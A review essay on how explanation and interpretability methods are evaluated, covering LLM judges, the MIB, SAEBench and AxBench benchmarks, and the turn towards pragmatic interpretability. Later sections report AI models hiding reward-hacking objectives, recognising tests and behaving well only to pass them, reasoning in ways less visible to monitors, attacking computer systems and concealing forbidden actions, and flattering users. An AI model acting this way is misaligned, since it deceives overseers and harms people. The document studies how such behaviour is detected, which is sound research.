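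Other researchers use language models as judges. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 take the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user and rate explanations on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability. To validate the ratings, 48 people rated four explanations for a single case about whether a telecom customer would leave. The researchers averaged each explanation's ratings on each quality, and the 32 human averages had a rank correlation of 0.693 with GPT-5.4's.

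That number is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because it mixes differences between explanations with differences between qualities. If people and GPT-5.4 both gave every explanation high marks for clarity and low marks for transparency, their ratings would correlate even if they disagreed about which explanation was best. For single qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.000 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability, the quality closest to practical help. Each of these figures is based on only four explanations, so neither extreme is strong evidence.

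GPT-5.4 also rated faithfulness without running the model. Its ratings barely correlated (−0.127) with how much the model's output changed when important features were removed. The prompt named the explanation method, so GPT-5.4 may have rated SHAP partly on its reputation, as some of Krishna and colleagues' participants did. Fleischhauer and colleagues present the system as a way to screen explanations before testing them with people, not as a replacement for human judgement. Even a perfect correlation with human ratings would show only that GPT-5.4 can predict what people say about an explanation, which is a poor guide to whether the explanation helped them.

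### When is a formal score enough?

Freiesleben and König consider it a misconception that every paper on explanations needs a study with people. They separate the question of what counts as an explanation of something from the question of which explanation is good for a particular person, and argue that only the second needs experiments. Without conceptual and mathematical work on the first, researchers would have to search an unlimited space of possible explanations by trial and error.

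Freiesleben and König also think a formal test is enough for some purposes. If researchers use a model to estimate a quantity, they can compare methods by speed and accuracy, as with any other estimation method. This is convincing because the goal doesn't require anyone to understand anything. Their other exception, for kinds of explanation that people have already tested, is riskier, since Buçinca and colleagues got different results when they changed only the task. Earlier studies can justify a formal test only if they involved a similar task.

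Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a compromise. Researchers would choose one task and check whether an automatic score predicts how well people perform it. They would treat properties such as stability or brevity as hypotheses about what helps with that task, rather than as virtues in themselves. Using the scores between studies with people would make research cheaper, but researchers would still need those studies.

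Suppose the bank wants its loan officers to catch wrongful refusals. Researchers could give the officers explanations from several methods, count how many wrongful refusals they catch with each, and look for a score that ranks the methods in the same order. The bank could then use that score to screen new methods for this task, but it would have no reason to rely on the score when choosing explanations to help applicants get their next loan.

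Such a check needs many explanation methods as well as many loan officers. Four methods can be ranked in 24 ways, so a useless score has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them perfectly. If researchers try eight unrelated and useless scores, the chance that at least one ranks the methods perfectly is about 29%. Because people will optimise whichever score passes, researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with the new methods that score best.

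## What have shared benchmarks shown about methods that look inside language models?

Experiments with people work well for testing explanations that a loan officer or a student can read. Mechanistic interpretability mostly produces circuits and lists of features that only specialists look at, and for years they had no common way to test them. Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so researchers can't count how many of them a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found.

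Researchers who proposed a new method usually compared it with older ones on a test they chose themselves. Even "faithfulness" had two meanings for circuits. Some researchers wanted a circuit to contain the parts that help a model perform a task, while others wanted every part that affects its performance, including those that hurt it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that some studies searched for a circuit under one meaning and scored it under the other.

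Because ground truth is missing, researchers can plant a mechanism or behaviour in a model and see which methods find it, or they can compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, such as prompting, on a practical task. MIB adds a more direct check by changing a model's internal activity and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

### Finding the parts behind a behaviour

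MIB (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) has two tracks. The first tests whether methods can find the circuit behind a behaviour. The tasks include arithmetic, school science questions and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

To test a circuit, MIB runs the model on this sentence but replaces the activity of everything outside the circuit with its activity on a second prompt, for instance one with the names swapped. If the circuit contains what matters, the model should still answer "Mary". Let *m* be the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured on the raw scores from which it calculates probabilities. Then

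faithfulness = (*m* with the circuit − *m* with nothing) / (*m* with the whole model − *m* with nothing)

where "nothing" means that the researchers have replaced the activity of every component. Suppose *m* is 4 for the whole model, −2 with nothing and 2.5 with the circuit (all invented figures). Faithfulness is then 4.5/6 = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the difference. The value can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out the parts favouring "John" may prefer "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does.

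MIB calculates faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and draws a curve. One metric, CPR, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Here is an invented example with only three sizes and straight lines between them:

| Method | 10% of connections | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
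|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.815 | **0.085** |
| B | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | **1.070** | 0.170 |

B is better for finding out what helps the model answer correctly, while A is better for finding out how the model behaves as a whole, including its mistakes. Mueller and colleagues consider both goals valid, so they gave each its own metric instead of arguing over what "faithfulness" means.

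The most direct way to measure a connection's importance is to replace its activity and see how the output changes, but this takes a separate run for every connection. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. The table compares the direct method with three versions of attribution patching on the sentence task. The last column comes from a model with a planted circuit and gives the probability that a method scores a connection inside that circuit above one outside it, so guessing would give about 0.5. MIB took the idea of planting a circuit from InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark of models with hand-made circuits.

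| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | Planted circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Direct replacement | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, average activity | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| With integrated gradients on the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| With integrated gradients on the activity | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Integrated gradients on the inputs did best overall on MIB's tasks. All the serious methods beat random scores on the two ordinary models, which some heatmap methods failed to do in their own sanity checks. The direct method did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5, although it measures exactly what the others only estimate. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss those that matter only in combination.

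The methods rank differently on the planted circuit. Attribution patching with average activity was better than the overall winner at finding this circuit, but scored far worse on the ordinary models. One reason may be that this version replaces activity with an average, whereas the CMD test replaces it with activity from a second prompt. Mueller and colleagues expected methods that use the same kind of replacement as the test to have an advantage. Another possible reason is that a planted circuit differs from the circuits that models learn by themselves. The results don't show which explanation is right.

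### Finding where a model stores a variable

The second track tests methods for finding where a model keeps a particular piece of information. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by adding 7 and 5, carrying the 1, and getting 42. Adding 30 and 47 involves no carrying. To test a method that picks out where the model stores the carried digit, researchers can copy the activity at that place from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25. If the method has found the right place, the model should leave out the carried 1 and answer 32. The score is the percentage of such tests in which the model gives the predicted answer.

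No method did well on the carried digit. The best average for Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta, was 54%, and the results for Google's Gemma-2 were at chance level. But these models may add numbers without carrying, in which case there was no carried digit for the methods to find. Similarly, some genomic models may never have learned the motif that biologists expected to see in the heatmap.

On other tasks, the methods separated more clearly. These are average scores for Gemma-2:

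| Method | Continent of a city | Answer to a multiple-choice question |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 75 | 95 |
| Neurons | 66 | 84 |
| SAE features | 64 | 73 |
| All of the activity at once | 48 | 61 |

Distributed alignment search had a built-in advantage because it uses labelled examples to learn the directions in the model's activity that score highest on this test. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is fairer because the same procedure selected the relevant ones in both cases, and SAE features did no better. But the test doesn't measure whether a person could understand the selected neurons, and researchers built SAEs mainly for readability.

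### Do better training scores mean better autoencoders?

Developers train SAEs to have few features active at once and to rebuild the model's activity accurately, and they have mostly judged SAEs by those two criteria. In theory, an SAE with unlimited features could do both perfectly by using a separate feature for every state of the model, which would explain nothing. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) therefore scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics.

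Some of the metrics resemble practical tasks, such as removing a model's knowledge of biology without damaging its other knowledge, or removing gender bias from a classifier of professions. Others test for known faults such as feature absorption, in which a feature for words that start with S might activate on only 95% of those words because more specific features activate on the rest instead.

SAEs with better training scores did not reliably do better on these metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality, reconstructed the model's activity slightly less accurately than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger SAEs generally reconstructed activity more accurately but had worse absorption. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the eight metrics into one score, because users have different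 priorities and any weighting would be arbitrary.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had contributed to SAEBench, calls it the de facto standard for SAEs and examines six of its metrics. Part of the audit uses artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which combines 16,384 known features into data that resembles a language model's activity. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and built another by hand that contained the true features.

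The spurious correlation removal metric tests an SAE by deleting a fixed number of its features to remove bias from a classifier. It ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 10 deletions, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the SAEs' true quality, but with 500 the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Another metric, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether deleting the features for one class affects other classes. With 500 deletions, its scores on a real language model fell as the SAEs were trained for longer.

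Karvonen and colleagues had invented these two metrics for SAEBench, and both were among the five on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. The case for that design is therefore weaker than it looked, but it is still supported by metrics that did better in the audit. One of these is RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can make a model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that the city's language is French.

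Small improvements are harder still to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, three times each from different random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance would. On nine of the others, a different variant came first in each of the three training runs, so choosing a winner from a single run would have been largely random. Four of the seven scores that did distinguish the variants measured how well the SAE rebuilt the model's activity, which matters less than the other goals SAEBench was meant to measure, and the scores for those goals were noisier.

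More data can fix at least some of this. The most reliable metric in the audit measures how well a few features identify a known concept, such as the language of a text, and it uses 113 datasets, compared with five in SAEBench's original version. More data won't solve everything, though. Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained SAEs on three kinds of test, including this one and automatic labelling. A benchmark could include random features as a control, just as heatmap researchers include untrained networks.

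### Steering against a simple prompt

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability methods with tools that developers already use. One of its tasks is steering, or making a model bring a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers. Interpretability methods do this by changing the model's internal activity as it runs. The ordinary alternatives are to ask for the concept in the prompt or to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples).

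A language model separately marks each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks. Marks of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. A single 0 makes the overall score 0, so a model that writes about the bridge but ignores the question scores 0. The second task is to detect whether a text contains the concept, where guessing would score 0.5.

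| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, a cheap form of it | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with example texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Prompting won at steering by a wide margin. Difference in means, which simply subtracts a model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it, beat SAEs on both tasks. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, lost to prompting on the benchmark they created, which makes AxBench hard to dismiss as the kind of self-serving test that Freiesleben and König criticize.

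Wu and colleagues blame the SAEs' poor results partly on bad labels. A language model wrote the labels, which often described single words when the feature stood for something more abstract. The last two rows of the table show the effect of ignoring the labels and using example texts to choose the feature. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods, but steering didn't improve. Bad labels therefore explain most of the failure at detection, but a feature that recognises a concept well may still be poor at producing it.

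In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied with a better way to choose features. They matched features with tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and also required each feature to score well on a measure that predicts its effect on the model's output. With these features, SAEs scored close to LoRA on AxBench's scale but still below prompting.

The reply shows that some SAE features steer well. It doesn't show that an SAE will have a good feature for whichever concept a user needs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag, while AxBench started with 500 concepts and required a result for each. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That would be a good objection if AxBench were meant to measure how well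 SAEs describe a model. But for someone who just wants the model to mention baseball, prompting's success is a reason to use it.

### Looking for something nobody has named

AxBench and MIB's second track both specify the concept in advance. This suits supervised methods, which need labelled examples of it. SAEs don't need labels, and their supporters value them largely because they might reveal something nobody thought to look for. A fair test of whether they can do this would have to hide the concept from the people using them.

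In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran such a test. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that rated its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its insides and its training data. The exercise shows that this access helps, but the successful teams combined SAEs with searches of the data and ordinary questioning, so it is less clear what the SAEs contributed.

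*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, describes how researchers planted deceptive behaviour that standard tests of a model's outputs missed. Others then detected it from the model's internal activity. But the people who built the detector knew what kind of behaviour to expect, which made the task easier than searching without knowing what to look for.

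Later auditing tests have given the investigation to AI agents, which can try many tools without a human team. Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools give these agents no clear advantage over questioning the model and studying its answers. Their example is activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's internal activity. Prompting is similarly hard to beat at steering. The auditing result applies to today's tools and agents, and agents might do better if they were trained to use the tools.

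### Did the benchmarks bring researchers together?

The most deliberate attempt to unite researchers around one of these benchmarks, MIB, was a contest at the BlackboxNLP workshop. Four teams submitted ten methods in total, which the organizers scored on test data the teams couldn't see (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

The teams did make progress. One averaged the scores from four circuit-finding methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 on the sentence task, compared with 2.30 for the best of MIB's original methods. Another discarded connections that helped in some samples of examples and hurt in others, and got especially good CMD scores. Both teams built directly on other groups' published methods, which is how common tests sped up work in speech recognition.

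But the contest produced no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric. The comparison also has large gaps. The team that averaged four methods reported results for only three of the eleven combinations of model and task, perhaps because it lacked computing power, and no published entry has a score for the planted circuit.

In the second track, a single team raised the score for locating a city's continent in Llama-3.1 from 75 to 84 by adding a non-linear step to distributed alignment search. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't contain, because they learn to compute the variable themselves. A simpler version of the method did about as well, which is somewhat reassuring. For the carried digit, the non-linear method scored 53 and the original 54.

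SAEBench and AxBench have had more influence on how researchers argue. Jørgensen and Hansen defended SAEs using a benchmark their critics had devised, so the two sides can agree on how far SAEs trail prompting. Chanin used SAEBench to show what a better version of it would need. Some researchers have also changed what they work on. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority in 2025 after its own negative results.

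Barez and colleagues, who come from more than a dozen institutions, still found no widely accepted standard for benchmarks or evaluation in 2026. They describe researchers who choose favourable examples, leave out simple baselines and seldom report failures. They also observe that researchers judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct a model's activity, circuits by how much of its behaviour they recover, and steering methods by how much they change its output, although all three are used for steering.

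Their remedy is to test every method on five qualities:

- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether a component's importance score matches the effect of changing that component.
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour the explanation covers.
- **Stability:** whether the result survives a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt.
- **Causal validity:** whether the components are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it.
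- **Human interpretability:** whether people predict or repair the model better with the explanation.

Barez and colleagues list MIB, SAEBench and AxBench only under causal validity. Of the five qualities, human interpretability is probably the furthest from having a common benchmark, because measuring it requires experiments with people. The proposal may also recreate some old disagreements, because necessity and sufficiency closely resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency for highlighted words, two metrics that can rank explanations in opposite orders. Barez and colleagues give no rule for weighing the five qualities, and they acknowledge that their formulas are not the only reasonable ones.

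### Are the tests too artificial?

A common complaint about these benchmarks is that they use toy settings. MIB's largest model has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and two-digit addition is very different from the behaviour that worries safety researchers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso answer this well for their own benchmark by presenting it as a minimum requirement. Their artificial data contain exactly the kind of features that SAEs assume, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. One design reconstructed the activity more accurately by exploiting interference between features, but it did not learn the true features, and on a real language model that improvement could easily have been mistaken for progress.

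This defence works only for rejecting methods, because a method that passes may still depend on something peculiar to the artificial data. Even small changes to the data can matter a great deal. When Chanin varied the design of the artificial model, the correlation between the spurious correlation removal metric and the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Testing on just one version could therefore have made the metric look excellent or worthless. Benchmark designers can guard against this by planting many different mechanisms and trusting only the results that hold for most of them.

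It is also uncertain whether a mechanism that nobody planted has one correct description. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks trained to combine elements of mathematical groups, which is about as simple a subject as the field has. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained the algorithm these networks had learned. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team found both incomplete and offered a broader explanation that covered them. This looks like ordinary scientific progress, but a benchmark that used the 2023 explanation as its ground truth would have scored the better ones as wrong.

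Another objection is that the methods were designed for different purposes. This is some reason not to rank SAEs below distributed alignment search, which requires researchers to specify the variable in advance. The objection is weaker when people use the methods for the same job. Someone who proposes an SAE for steering or auditing can reasonably expect it to be compared with prompting, whatever the SAE's designers intended.

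## Should practical usefulness be the common goal?

When Wu and colleagues compared SAEs with prompting, they judged an interpretability method by how useful it was as a tool. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Hadas Orgad and colleagues want researchers to apply this standard to all interpretability research, judging work by what it enables people to do. They think the field has enough methods but no agreed criteria for success.

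### What counts as actionable

Orgad and colleagues call research on a model actionable if it produces insights that guide actions toward some goal outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. If a bank learns from SHAP that its model relies on age, and therefore drops age from the model, the explanation is actionable. The explanation is not actionable if the bank only uses the finding to improve SHAP, or if its lawyers had already told it to drop age.

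Actionability comes in degrees. Concreteness is how precisely researchers describe the action, and validation is how well they have tested whether it helps. A paper on the loan model might:

- suggest that its findings could make lending fairer (vague and untested);
- recommend removing age and retraining the model (concrete but untested);
- remove age, retrain the model, and report that it refuses fewer creditworthy older people with no rise in defaults (concrete and tested).

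One concrete and tested example in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* is a study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to human players. By contrast, a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues recommended no specific action. It described some layers of a language model as a memory, where each neuron responds to a pattern and supplies what the model associates with it. Orgad and colleagues still consider such exploratory work essential.

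Validation matters because false explanations also change decisions. If a misleading heatmap persuades a loan officer to overturn a correct refusal, only checking the outcome would show that the explanation did harm.

Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability as evidence that the field falls short. For 21.8% of the submitted papers, at least one reviewer objected that the work wasn't actionable enough. The figure is hard to interpret. People who submit to a workshop with that name presumably try to be actionable, so the share could be higher elsewhere. But a paper counted even if only one reviewer objected, and reviewers at such a workshop may have been unusually strict.

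### Comparing with the simple alternative

The most demanding criterion applies to methods meant to change how a model behaves. Orgad and colleagues want these methods compared with prompting and fine-tuning. They complain that interpretability researchers grade "on a curve" by comparing their methods only with each other.

Suppose a developer wants to stop a chatbot from recommending drug doses, and has 100 cases in which it does so. An older steering method prevents 40 of them, a new one prevents 60, and a sentence in the prompt prevents 75 (all invented figures). The new method looks like a large advance if it is compared only with the older one, but the prompt works better than both.

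The method might still be worth having. If it also prevents 15 of the 25 cases that the prompt misses, the two together prevent 90. Researchers should therefore test the combination as well as each method alone. Orgad and colleagues want to measure "marginal leverage gained over simpler methods", which can include the gain from combining the two.

Their other criteria depend on what the explanation is supposed to change:

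| What should change | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The model | Whether changing the identified component has the predicted effect, leaves other behaviour alone, and works in other models |
| What users do | Whether they perform better, understand the explanation, and get the same explanation when they run the method again |
| Policy | Whether auditors and regulators can do something new, or do it more cheaply than by blunt measures such as pausing deployment |

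Faithfulness is still one of the criteria. If researchers claim to have found the component that compares items when a model sorts a list, they should be able to use it to swap two particular items in the output.

Orgad and colleagues also argue that a successful application is evidence for the explanation behind it, because a mere artefact of the analysis would be unlikely to help. This is partly right, but an intervention can work for reasons its designers have misunderstood. Usefulness also does not require understanding, since prompting steers a model well without explaining anything about its insides.

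### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved towards this standard before Orgad and colleagues published. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team would instead work directly on problems that have to be solved for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to go well.

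The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which have an objective result and stand in for a larger goal. One example is discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the larger goal. Hsia and colleagues' condition for a useful benchmark is much the same. Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the chain of thought, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

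Their main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its internal activity for this recognition, subtracted it, and saw misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses this case to argue that simple steering can work better than complex methods.

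The example is impressive, but the 8% needs interpretation. If the subtracted direction also represented some ordinary caution, subtracting it would itself have caused part of the misbehaviour. Researchers therefore have to know quite a lot about what they changed before they can use the number.

Nanda and colleagues give two reasons for the change. The first is progress in AI. More capable models let researchers study worrying behaviour directly, but most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps in complex environments. The second is disappointment with their own field. Anything close to full reverse-engineering still seems far off, and useful results have come from very incomplete understanding.

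They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They admit that although they made SAEs reconstruct a model's activity more accurately, they couldn't say what a lower error meant unless it was zero. They learned more by testing whether a classifier built on a few SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, as they had predicted, but the prediction turned out to be mostly false.

Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that its main aim used to be to understand networks fully, by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work at once or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what has happened to the models:

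- **Monitoring.** Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading what a model writes may therefore reveal fewer problems in future.
- **Investigations.** AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find the cause, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.
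- **Prediction.** The team wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

Both laboratories still do basic science. Anthropic's team continues to study how models think and how they generalise from their training, at several levels of detail rather than only through the smallest parts. DeepMind's team allows curiosity-driven projects if researchers start in a setting that is likely to be useful, set a time limit and check the result on a proxy task. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed, and they don't ask others to stop it.

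The change at both companies is significant, but it is weaker evidence about what the rest of the field should do. Both companies have to decide whether their own models are safe to release, and their researchers can look inside those models. Most interpretability methods require this access, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. A university group that adopted the same goal would have to work on other models and hope that the results also apply to the commercial ones.

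### A useful tool that may not be faithful

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are an example of research that can be judged by its uses. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One describes a third model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild that activity from the description.

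During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines. This result is more encouraging than Barez and colleagues' finding that mechanistic tools gave such agents no clear advantage.

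However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post criticising DeepMind's new approach, objects that the describing model can invent the very thoughts a monitor is looking for. It adds that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given description.

How much evidence a description needs depends on how it is used. An auditor can treat it as a lead and check it by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. Someone who relied on the description alone, for instance to decide whether a company had been negligent, would need much better evidence that it was true.

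### The defence of curiosity

Eight days after DeepMind's announcement, the interpretability researcher David Bau published the essay *In defense of curiosity*. According to Orgad and colleagues, Bau defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to actionable insights.

One reader of DeepMind's post made a similar case, citing Newton and Darwin. The reader argued that they could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them, and would probably have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another reader replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. A third noted that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about.

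*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, yet researchers who do it have to compete on usefulness with people who only write prompts. It argues that the work that survives is "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding". If that is right, laboratories can't simply add a usefulness score to their existing standards, because the score will gradually displace those standards.

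Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field partly by pointing to its results. For example, researchers who studied the limits of early methods for representing word order in models found better ones, which helped models handle very long texts. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it, and Potts credits their discovery with improving another family of language models.

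Potts counts informal analysis of networks as interpretability, which makes his claim easier to defend because anyone who improves a network has probably studied it somehow. The sceptics mostly doubt specialised tools such as circuits and SAEs, and the history of word-order schemes doesn't resolve those doubts.

Potts gives the sceptics more credit on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, neither step required analysing the model's circuits. In August 2025, Potts still had no example of interpretability succeeding in safety. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon afterwards is a reasonable candidate, although it used only a simple technique.

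He also points out that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption used it, and neural networks seemed a dead end until recently. These examples are a good reason not to dismiss a field outright, but they only weakly support funding one, because they leave out the obscure fields that stayed obscure.

### Are networks easier to read than researchers thought?

DeepMind's team changed course partly because full reverse-engineering seemed out of reach. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the pessimism behind such decisions rests on a mistake. Cammarata had helped produce the original evidence that single neurons are hard to interpret.

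The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took such neurons as signs of superposition, in which concepts are spread over many neurons. SAEs are meant to undo this spreading. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

He retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, and after the changes 99% to 100% were. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than one kind of car, instead of mixing unrelated ones.

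For language models the evidence is more preliminary. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction, or pole, separately. In the open model Qwen3-32B he estimates that:

- about 90% of poles have one main job;
- about 7% have two related jobs;
- 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

He explains many apparently mixed neurons by how they change during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think it responded to unrelated things.

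In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. That figure can't be compared directly with the later 90%, because the models, the tools and the definition of "interpretable" all changed. Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on how much weak activity is included and what counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines, and researchers could reasonably call that one thing or two.

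Other researchers were less impressed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports his objection that it stretches the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

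Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right. A mechanic might name 90% of the parts in an engine without knowing how it runs. Cammarata himself says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Later measurements suggest that they could matter a lot. In November 2026, his colleague Curt Tigges and others published a technical companion to the essay. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), they kept only the most active neurons in each layer for each token. When they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of the model chosen for that token, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. But in a model with, say, 40 layers, 320 neurons per layer would still add up to 12,800 for one token.

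inneratom-ai applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore cleaner by one measure, while a person who wants to follow a single prediction has far more to read.

Superposition may also exist in only some parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little of it in the neurons Cammarata studies, partly because it would cause too much interference. But she expects something like it in the residual stream, the shared channel through which layers pass information, because compression is needed more there. Many SAEs work on that channel, so they could still be needed even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

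### Useful for what?

Even if everyone accepted that research should be useful, they would still disagree about some of the field's clearest successes. Potts and Orgad et al. both credit interpretability with a practical benefit because the discovery of induction heads inspired better model designs. But some researchers hold that safety is the only proper goal, and regard performance improvements as a danger because they may speed up the development of risky systems. These researchers might consider the same discovery harmful.

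The practical advice conflicts too. Anthropic's team has moved towards present-day safety work, while Potts recommends that the field diversify away from safety and improve models. Orgad and colleagues want a broader goal that covers both and centres on human users, but that goal wouldn't help a researcher with one year of funding choose between them.

Even the word "actionable" has two meanings. In research on recourse, a fact is actionable only if the applicant can change it, which rules out the age of the 62-year-old woman the bank refused. Under Orgad and colleagues' definition, her age may be the most actionable fact in the case, because a regulator could use it to make the bank replace its model.

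Agreeing on usefulness would still require researchers to name a decision their work could change, test whether it does, and compare the result with a simpler method. A safety researcher and a product developer can both check whether a steering method beats a prompt, even if they want to steer models towards different things. Agreement would also expose claims about trust or transparency that don't identify anyone who would act differently. But it wouldn't give researchers a way to rank a method that helps auditors against one that helps loan applicants.

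### Judging basic research in the near term

Orgad and colleagues reply to Bau that they want a yardstick but don't require every project to be useful immediately. This reply answers the philosophical objection better than the practical one. If conferences and funders adopt the yardstick, researchers who need a job next year will probably choose projects that score well on it.

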